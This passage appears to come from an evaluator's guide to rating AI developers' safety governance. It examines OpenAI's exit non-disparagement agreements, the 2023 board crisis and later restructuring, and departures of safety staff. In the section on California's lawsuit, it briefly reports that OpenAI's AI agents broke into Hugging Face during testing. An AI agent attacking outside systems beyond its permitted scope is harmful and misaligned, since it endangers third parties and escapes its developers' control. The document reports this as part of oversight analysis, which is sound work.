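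OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even if they refused to sign. So the threat may have been a bluff, but departing staff had no good way to find out because the secrecy clause stopped former employees from telling them what had happened.

Nobody has published a count of the people who signed the exit agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 might have, but it based the figure on an incomplete list of former staff, not on signatures. Such a list can include people who never signed, such as Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who either turned the agreement down or never received one.

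### OpenAI's apology and who signed the papers

Altman apologised the day after Piper's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

On 22 May OpenAI went further and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company confirmed the next day that it was releasing most former employees.

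The documents cast doubt on the claim that leaders did not know about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Vox found his signature on a separation letter that stated the condition plainly in one sentence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman signed the holding company's papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

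Altman's signature proves only that he had the chance to know, since chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying directly to employees about how much he knew. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he said that much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose money if Musk won.

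Both explanations reflect badly on OpenAI. If Altman knew, his apology was false, and outsiders have reason to trust his other statements less. If he did not, the company made a severe threat to departing staff for about five years without its chief executive noticing, which is a failure of oversight.

### What the release left in place

Piper wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely retracted the agreements. All of the roughly half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand later told her that the company had released them. She wrote that people who signed before 2019 did not reliably receive the message releasing them, but could get a release by asking.

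According to Piper, the exception for mutual agreements covered Ilya Sutskever, the former board member and superalignment leader, and probably the former OpenAI executives who founded Anthropic. Some of the people best placed to comment on OpenAI's leadership therefore remained bound by their agreements.

Even former employees whom OpenAI had released from exit terms could be unsure what they were allowed to say. One who had worked there in 2017 received an email lifting the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but not the secrecy clause. He could now criticise OpenAI but thought he still could not mention the agreement, so he wrote back to ask for permission. The METR researcher noticed that under the original agreement both sides had to sign any change, but OpenAI had sent only an email.

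OpenAI's first statements also left its control over share sales unclear. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This did not rule out OpenAI treating former employees differently because of what they had signed or said.

### The complaint to the SEC

The Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 about a formal complaint that whistleblowers had recently filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They wanted the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had broken Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency.

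The complaint covered more than vested equity. In a letter to Altman, Senator Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, raised concerns about OpenAI's employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and whether the SEC had investigated it. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, what the information was, and whether OpenAI had allowed each disclosure. An answer to the last question could have been direct evidence of suppression, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

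The SEC also does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. This is weak evidence that OpenAI complied with the law, because the SEC rarely comments on investigations and can close them without a public finding. It still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the agency fined the retailer Foot Locker that month over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing.

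An SEC finding against OpenAI would not show whether the agreements hid anything. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR without knowing of any employee whom KBR's wording had stopped from reporting a violation. The rule also protects only reports of possible securities law violations, so a dangerous model would concern the SEC mainly if OpenAI had misled investors about it.

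### What former staff disclosed

If the agreements had kept safety information from the public, some of it should have come out after May 2024. Kokotajlo provided the best example in June, when he told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

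This was new and clearly about safety, since a company had given users a model without the agreed review. But Kokotajlo had never signed the exit agreement. His case fits the idea that the terms silenced those who did sign, though someone willing to risk $1.7 million for the right to speak is also more likely than most to use it.

The next disclosure, which Grassley recounts, was a July 2024 Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The model launched four days before Piper revealed the agreements, so the agreements could not have hidden the problem for long.

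Later criticism has mostly been about the company's direction. The 12 former employees who asked to join Musk's case in April 2025 had mainly held safety and policy jobs, according to Goldman, but their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Under the old terms, filing it would have put them at risk of a claim for damages. They gave the public informed criticism of OpenAI but did not report a particular dangerous capability.

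The title of Platformer's June 2024 column *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expresses a natural doubt about former staff's criticism of OpenAI. If they had seen serious hazards, readers might have expected them to describe those hazards once they were free to speak.

Former employees were still only partly free to speak, because OpenAI lifted the ban on disparagement but left ordinary confidentiality duties in place. After May 2024 they could safely say that they thought OpenAI's published safety plans were inadequate, which they could not do before, but they still could not normally publish the result of an internal test that a model had failed. The METR researcher likewise argued that the disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information.

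The clause therefore probably suppressed expert opinion more than secret facts. That is still a loss, because a former insider can tell the public which of a company's claims to doubt. But a rater who counts the agreements should describe them as a restriction on criticism, not as proof that OpenAI concealed a hazard.

### Whether signatories felt constrained

Some former OpenAI staff had taken jobs in which the public relied on them to judge AI companies. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed people at evaluation groups and at the American and British government AI safety institutes who might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and argued that the public could hardly trust an evaluator who was legally barred from criticising a leading developer. Several of those named replied that they had never signed one, so the problem was smaller than the first version of the list implied.

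The METR researcher, who had signed, gave the most detailed account. They said fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and it had not occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity, which they sold in 2023. They had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still had some effect, because they wanted AI companies to trust them to keep agreements and confidential information.

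This researcher thought other pressures mattered more than non-disparagement clauses. The researcher ranked confidentiality agreements first, then the informal power of AI companies, which can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. Many researchers also prefer to be seen as neutral experts. If that is right, removing non-disparagement clauses leaves most of the pressure in place, and a rater who checks only for those clauses will miss it.

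Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, called it highly inappropriate for OpenAI to issue the agreements so widely and aggressively. But he doubted that they had much effect on people in policy and evaluation, whose work rarely involves disparaging a company. He thought that suing a former employee would have looked so bad for OpenAI that the agreements' effect depended on how constrained each person felt. He also thought that some may never have noticed the clause. He disclosed that he still had a financial interest in the company.

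His critics replied that the public cannot see how constrained someone feels. An official might honestly believe that an agreement had never influenced her work, but people relying on that work would want to know about the agreement and judge for themselves. OpenAI's secrecy clause hid the conflict of interest as well as the criticism. This objection holds even if every signatory behaved properly.

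One participant in the discussion suggested that proof of suppression would be a case where someone in a position of trust had to judge OpenAI and said something bland, and it later emerged that they probably knew of something bad and withheld it because of the non-disparagement agreement rather than ordinary confidentiality. No public case appears to meet this standard, but it is very hard to establish why someone withheld information. The signatories who described their experience are also a poor sample, because those who felt most constrained had the most reason not to speak publicly.

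### Comparable terms at Anthropic and Meta

Like OpenAI, Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses. It put them in severance agreements, some of which it conceded were unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed. It renounced the clauses in July 2024, after a public allegation about them, and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Meta included confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in the severance agreements it offered to workers it laid off in 2022. A judge at the National Labor Relations Board later held those terms unlawful. The case concerned workers' right to discuss their working conditions and act together, so it is weak evidence about how Meta handles dangerous models. In 2026, Meta was still enforcing its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote a memoir about Facebook. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's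 written whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but told the company to bring its culture into line with the policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff received for signing | Equity they had already earned | Severance pay | Severance pay |
| Reported threat to vested equity | Yes | No | No |
| What the company did later | Dropped the clauses in May 2024, except mutual ones | Renounced them in July 2024 | Was still enforcing one in 2026 |

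An ordinary non-disparagement clause is only weak evidence that a developer is careless, since even Anthropic, which has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, used such clauses. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 developers were careless. If 60% of the careless developers and 50% of the careful ones used these clauses, finding one would raise the probability that a developer was careless only from 30% to 34%.

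A threat to take earned equity could be much more informative, because such threats seem to be rare. A California employment lawyer told Vox that OpenAI's was "egregious and unusual". If, hypothetically, 10% of careless developers and 2% of careful ones made such threats, finding one would raise the probability that a developer is careless from 30% to 68%. The real rates can't be estimated from the one known case among the leading developers.

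A company's response to exposure may be a better guide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up their clauses once they became public, while Meta went to arbitration to enforce one. Ranking the three by their responses would put Meta last, as the Index does for Governance. But this match does not confirm that a company's response predicts anything about safety, because reviewers had already lowered Meta's grade for enforcing the agreement.

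### OpenAI's present whistleblowing policy

OpenAI now publishes a whistleblowing policy, the Raising Concerns Policy. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute rated it almost as highly as Anthropic's and Google's, and gave it a fairly good mark for making clear that non-disparagement agreements cannot stop someone from reporting a safety problem.

Under the policy, an engineer who reports a hazard inside the company could expect a prompt reply, but she would have only partial protection if she went to a journalist after other routes had failed.

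The policy's largest gap is in protecting staff who report to external AI safety bodies, for which it earned no marks. The institute gathered its evidence about four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute partly about how one of them had communicated with METR. A policy that spelled out what staff may tell an outside evaluator would make such a dispute easier to judge and let researchers know in advance whether they could be dismissed for giving a warning.

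## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis as evidence about safety oversight

The board crisis passes the connection test more easily than most boardroom disputes because the directors who lost the dispute had the power to stop an OpenAI release. People still disagree about why they fired Altman. Some think he had kept them from overseeing the company, including its safety work. Others think he and the board had fallen out over trust and management, and that safety had little to do with it. Testimony from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both explanations.

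### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both and had a duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at any subject, benefits all of humanity. The independent directors, who were a majority, held no equity. On paper, neither investors nor staff had any say in who ran OpenAI. Microsoft, for example, had put more than $13 billion into the company by 2024 without getting a seat on the board, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

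In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for directors to do their job. The board gave no example and named no safety problem. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

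Executives soon told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, and said he disagreed. He also described a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He opposed the idea, and practical obstacles soon ended it.

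More than 95% of employees asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation, according to Bret Taylor, who became board chairman after the crisis. Many threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat (Fortune, 2024). Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors.

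### Toner's account of the safety processes

Toner gave her fullest public explanation on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* includes a transcript.

On safety, she said that he had several times given directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI, and that the board could therefore hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change. This part of her account matters most to a safety rating, because a board that is wrong about a company's controls cannot tell when they have failed. But she named no process, model or date, so outsiders can't check her claim.

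Her other examples bear on safety to different degrees. She said directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. If so, they had no chance to delay it. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which mainly concerns conflicts of interest. Finally, she said he lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. That was a struggle over who controlled the board, but a chief executive who can remove critical directors also weakens the board's oversight of safety.

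Toner denied that a frightening technical advance had prompted the dismissal. Taylor, replying for OpenAI, did not address her examples. He said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and he cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

### What the WilmerHale summary says

OpenAI's new board commissioned the review in December 2023, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. According to the summary, the directors' decision to remove Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". It also did not arise from concerns about the speed of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The lawyers found that the cause was a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman.

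This finding is good evidence against the popular story that directors dismissed Altman over a dangerous model, and Toner's account supports the same conclusion. But the finding concerns the directors' motive and leaves open whether Altman misinformed them about safety processes. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they no longer believe him, without fearing any particular product, and any false statements he made may still have weakened their oversight of safety.

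The lawyers concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately gave its reasons. They therefore accepted that the directors acted because they thought Altman was not candid, but the summary doesn't say whether the directors were right. They also found that the board acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed him, though his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The summary does criticise how the directors handled the dismissal. They acted quickly, gave important stakeholders no warning, made no full inquiry and did not let Altman answer their concerns. They also failed to foresee that removing him would destabilise the company.

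Readers have to take the summary largely on trust. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI did not give the full report to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review, according to OpenAI (2023). Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but both had joined the board through the settlement that ended the dispute under review and brought Altman back.

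### Sworn evidence from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case produced the first public testimony under oath about the crisis.

Murati gave the most specific evidence about safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip pre-release review by the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, his false statement could have led OpenAI to release a model without its normal safety check.

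Sutskever's evidence probably covers the same incident. Before the dismissal, he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. One section concerned what Altman had told Murati about a colleague's view of the safety board. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had relied on Murati and had not asked the colleague. Most or all of the memo's screenshots also came from her. A rater should therefore treat the memo and Murati's testimony on this point as one witness's account.

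Sutskever mostly described management problems. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that Altman's conduct had included undermining executives, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and said in his deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. This fits the second reading of the crisis, in which the dismissal ended a long internal feud. Sutskever also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience, which is consistent with the WilmerHale summary.

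Toner told the court that the decision had no single cause. She described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a board member before the crisis, partly supported her account of ChatGPT. Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about releasing it without communicating with the board (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

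Murati's evidence also gives Altman's defenders some support. She accused him of deceiving her and creating chaos, but she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart, and she evidently did not think his dishonesty was dangerous enough to make removing him worth that risk.

Altman called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer questioned him about the accusations of dishonesty, he mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

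Nearly all these witnesses have some stake in the matter. Murati and Sutskever each run an AI company that could compete with OpenAI. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. But Sutskever also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible. He still owned a stake in the company when he gave his deposition and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

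The court did not decide whether any of them was right about Altman. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted the finding. Musk said he would appeal, complaining that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. An appeal described that July in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is in a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Even if Musk won an appeal on the time limit, the reopened case would be about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so it might never produce a ruling on Altman's candour.

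### What the evidence says about Altman's candour

Raters can draw two conclusions from the crisis, one about Altman and one about the board's power, and they need different evidence for each.

The evidence that Altman misled colleagues is fairly strong. Several senior people who worked closely with him concluded that he misled them, and some have said so under oath. The evidence that he did so about safety is weaker, and consists mainly of Toner's general statement and one incident Murati described. Her testimony is about something Altman told an executive, so it doesn't confirm that he gave the directors false information about safety.

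A rater who accepts this evidence has a reason to put less trust in safety claims that rest on Altman's word alone.

### A dismissal that did not last

The directors had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. This suggests that the board's power was limited in practice, regardless of who was telling the truth.

If Altman had misled the board about safety, the directors had an excellent reason to remove him and still failed to keep him out. Even if he had been honest and his return corrected their mistake, the same pressure could have overturned a sound decision. The staff who signed the letter knew very little about the case against him, because the board's public statement gave no details and Sutskever had sent his memo only to the independent directors, although he thought Murati had probably seen it too. Whether the accusations were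 true can therefore have had little influence on most of those who signed.

Staff had other reasons to sign the letter. Toner said that some expected to make a lot of money from an upcoming share sale, that others loved their teams or feared for their jobs, and that some were afraid of Altman. She also said employees heard that the company would be destroyed unless he returned. Employees could have had any of these motives whether or not the dismissal was justified.

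The three outside directors' independence did not help them in the crisis. They held no equity, so they were free to put the mission first, but many of the people they needed to keep OpenAI running did hold equity. The board's last resort was to let the company collapse, and its members disagreed about whether that would serve the mission.

This argument has limits. The directors handled the dismissal badly, and staff might have supported a board that warned key people, published its evidence and named a specific danger. The crisis is therefore better evidence that unexplained dismissals will fail than that all dismissals will. Employees also lose much less when a model is delayed than when their chief executive is fired, so a board that could not remove Altman might still have been able to postpone a launch. The directors also won some concessions. Altman returned without his board seat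 and had to accept an investigation, and Toner said that he did not get a board entirely of his choosing.

One case is also weak evidence of how often such dismissals would fail. Suppose a reader starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 50%. After one failure in one attempt, the expected rate rises to (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or about 67%. The reader would still give a second dismissal under the same conditions a one in three chance of lasting.

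### The oversight structure since 2025

Those conditions have since changed. Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors added pressure in late 2024 with $6.6 billion of funding that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. The company first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight altogether. The campaign group Not For Private Gain points out that this plan would have made the nonprofit a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety.

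The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. After negotiating with them, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control. Since October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned about a quarter of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation also holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

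Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions. The most important for safety are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
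- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information it gets.
- Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must also stay off the company's board.
- The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights.

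OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, before these agreements, with Altman as a member until he left it later that year. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that its chair, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The attorneys general added a legal commitment, so OpenAI can no longer quietly weaken the committee.

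The new arrangement only partly fixes the problems of 2023. Toner complained that directors depended on the chief executive for information. Kolter now receives whatever the company's board receives, so managers who mislead that board would also mislead him. To avoid this, he would need his own contacts among the staff who test models.

The notice period would slow some settlements made under pressure. The 2023 crisis lasted less than a week, and an agreement that stripped the nonprofit of its rights would now take at least three weeks. But California's list does not cover replacing the nonprofit's own directors, which is how the 2023 crisis ended. Delaware must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may include replacing directors. In either state, advance notice gives officials time to object or go to court, but no automatic veto.

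None of the conditions stops employees from threatening to leave. Removing a chief executive may also have become harder, because the nonprofit now acts through a second board. If the company's directors refused to dismiss the chief executive, the nonprofit would have to replace them first. The two boards share most of their members, which makes such a refusal less likely but also makes the nonprofit less independent of the company.

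Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 board arguably tried to do so, and its failure strengthens his criticism, since the nonprofit's legal control did not decide the outcome.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California attorney general Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. He blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified,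 and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

The suit names both the nonprofit and the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested its claims, but the case could reveal a lot about OpenAI's present structure. The Safety and Security Committee's remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so it included the testing that led to the attack. Court documents might show what the committee knew about those tests and whether it asked for changes. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries. If that is true, the company is withholding information from one of the two officials whose oversight was meant to strengthen the nonprofit's.

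### Scoring the present structure

A rater should score an indicator about legal structure on the arrangement that exists now. The old board has gone, the safety committee has explicit powers, and two states can enforce promises that did not exist in 2023. If raters permanently deducted points for the crisis, OpenAI would get no credit for these changes.

The crisis still helps raters judge whether the nonprofit could win a serious dispute with the company's managers. There is no public example of it doing so since 2023, and until there is one, raters have reason to give the committee's written powers less than full credit.

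The same caution should apply to other developers, most of whose boards have never faced such a test. Meta's directors could not remove Mark Zuckerberg against his will, because he controls most of the shareholder votes. It would be odd to rank OpenAI below Meta on this point because OpenAI's directors tried and failed to remove their chief executive.

The evidence about Altman's candour is still relevant under OpenAI's new structure because he still runs the company. But it raises a problem for the AI Safety Index, which counts recent evidence double. The trial ended about two weeks before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition, but the witnesses described events from 2023 and earlier. Giving their testimony double weight would treat old conduct as recent. It would be better to date the conduct to when it happened and use the testimony to judge how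 likely the accusations are to be true.

A rater can also check some of the new safeguards directly. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second nonprofit director who does not sit on the company's board, and a rater can compare the two boards' membership lists to see whether it met that deadline. The committee's use of its powers is harder to check. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee has delayed each year without revealing what was wrong with the models.

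## Departures of safety staff and the safety work that followed

Safety researchers leave AI companies for many reasons, including better offers, so raters cannot conclude from departures alone that safety work has suffered. The 2024 exits from OpenAI are good evidence that the company fell short of a promise to its Superalignment team, but weaker evidence that its safety practice as a whole declined. Some of its safety work later improved, and its main rivals weakened their commitments too.

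### Six departures and the reasons given

| Person and role at OpenAI | Left | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, researcher on the inner workings of models | February 2024 | Leaders were not adequately addressing catastrophic risks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April 2024 | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
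| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | He wanted to work on a project that mattered to him personally |
| Jan Leike, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Safety had come second to products, and his team lacked computing power |
| Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | May 2024 | She wanted better decision-making, accountability and transparency |
| Miles Brundage, head of AGI readiness | October 2024 | He wanted to be independent and publish more freely |

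Only Leike made a claim that outsiders could check against records, since OpenAI must know how much computing power his team used. Saunders, Kokotajlo and Krueger mainly gave their judgement of the company. Their opinions deserve some weight because they had seen its work from inside, but a rater cannot test a loss of confidence directly. Kokotajlo was clearly sincere, since he risked most of his family's wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI, but he could still have been wrong.

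Departures over similar worries are stronger evidence if the people decided separately. In its Summer 2025 evidence, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Krueger announced her departure hours after the Superalignment leaders left. In her own statement, she said she had decided independently and had resigned a few hours before she heard about them. She was therefore not following their example, though all three may have been reacting to the same events.

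In a friendly farewell message, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. A month later he co-founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. The message is a poor guide to what he thought, because six months before writing it he had tried to remove Altman and accused him of lying. OpenAI's exit agreements also still barred criticism of the company at the time. Raters can therefore infer very little from a polite resignation from OpenAI in early 2024.

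Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. This serious warning is not a reason to grade OpenAI below its rivals. He also thought staff usually overestimated the downsides of raising concerns, though he acknowledged some colleagues saw them as significant. OpenAI dissolved his team after he left, and team member Rosie Campbell left too.

### The promised 20% of computing power

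In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", a system that could study how to make AI follow human intentions. OpenAI would then run this system on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to control systems much more capable than people. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, over four years.

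The promise was for a fixed amount of computing power, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI later owned. If the company's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. The announcement also set no yearly schedule. If OpenAI had spread the computing power evenly over the four years, the team would have received about a fifth of it by May 2024, when the company dissolved the team ten months after the announcement. If OpenAI had left most of it until the final year, the team would have been due very little by then.

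Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the computing power it was promised. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike also complained publicly that his team had struggled for computing power.

These accounts agree, but Fortune's sources were unnamed, and some may have been among those who left. The evidence is still fairly strong, because OpenAI could easily have rebutted the claim by publishing a figure for the team's use, and it does not appear to have done so.

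Closing the team also ended the arrangement more than three years early. OpenAI could have served the promise's purpose by giving the same resources to alignment research elsewhere in the company, but outsiders have no figures for that either.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over alignment research after Leike, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment. Unlike Leike, he wrote that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in the field, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support. Conditions may have improved after May, or the two men may have judged similar conditions differently.

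A rater can score the missing computing power without deciding who was right about OpenAI's culture. A company breaks a safety promise when it announces resources for safety research and does not provide them, and that would be true even if Leike had stayed.

### How many left, and out of how many

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of AGI and that about 16 remained. According to the New York Times, the company grew from about 770 employees during the board crisis to more than 1,700 by September 2024. By those figures, AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of employees to less than 1%.

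Some turnover is normal. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 67% of new hires at OpenAI stayed for two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 78% at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to losing about 18% of staff each year (0.82² ≈ 0.67). At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year. If people left independently of one another, the chance of losing at least 14 that year would be less than 1 in 3,000.

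Ordinary turnover is therefore a poor explanation for such a large drop, but one departure can lead to others. Researchers often follow a respected leader, and many reconsider their jobs when a company closes their team. The calculation does not show whether people left because of fears about safety, an internal quarrel, or an attractive offer from a rival.

The estimate of 30 also came from a prominent critic of OpenAI, who decided which jobs to include. He counted people who worked on the long-term problem of controlling AGI and left out many who tested current models for hazards such as help with biological weapons, so his figure is a poor basis for lowering a rating of pre-release testing.

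OpenAI has not published figures showing whether it rebuilt the lost capacity. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 evidence lists several safety teams at OpenAI under Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, and Mia Glaese, head of alignment. Their projects include automating alignment research, which resembles the old Superalignment plan. The entry gives no headcount, whereas Z.ai reported more than ten full-time technical staff in its safety centre. A yearly headcount, with the number of people who joined and left, would be much more useful to a rater than a list of team names.

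### Departures at OpenAI and its rivals since 2025

Safety staff kept leaving OpenAI after 2024, for various reasons. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left and warned about the whole industry, saying he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, joined Anthropic a year later, in what could have been a normal change of job.

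In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, a group of six or seven people who promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI moved them to other jobs. This was the third team with a safety-related name that the company had closed in two years, but a rater should not treat it as a loss of technical research comparable to the closure of Superalignment.

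Anthropic has also had public resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, not only AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, a criticism of working life at Anthropic that no one can check.

Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026. According to NDTV, he warned that AI could kill all humans, and he left before his equity had vested. Giving up that money makes it more credible that he believes his warning, but a fear about the technology as a whole is weak evidence about Anthropic's own safety practice. The evidence would be much stronger if he identified a test that Anthropic had skipped or a commitment it had broken.

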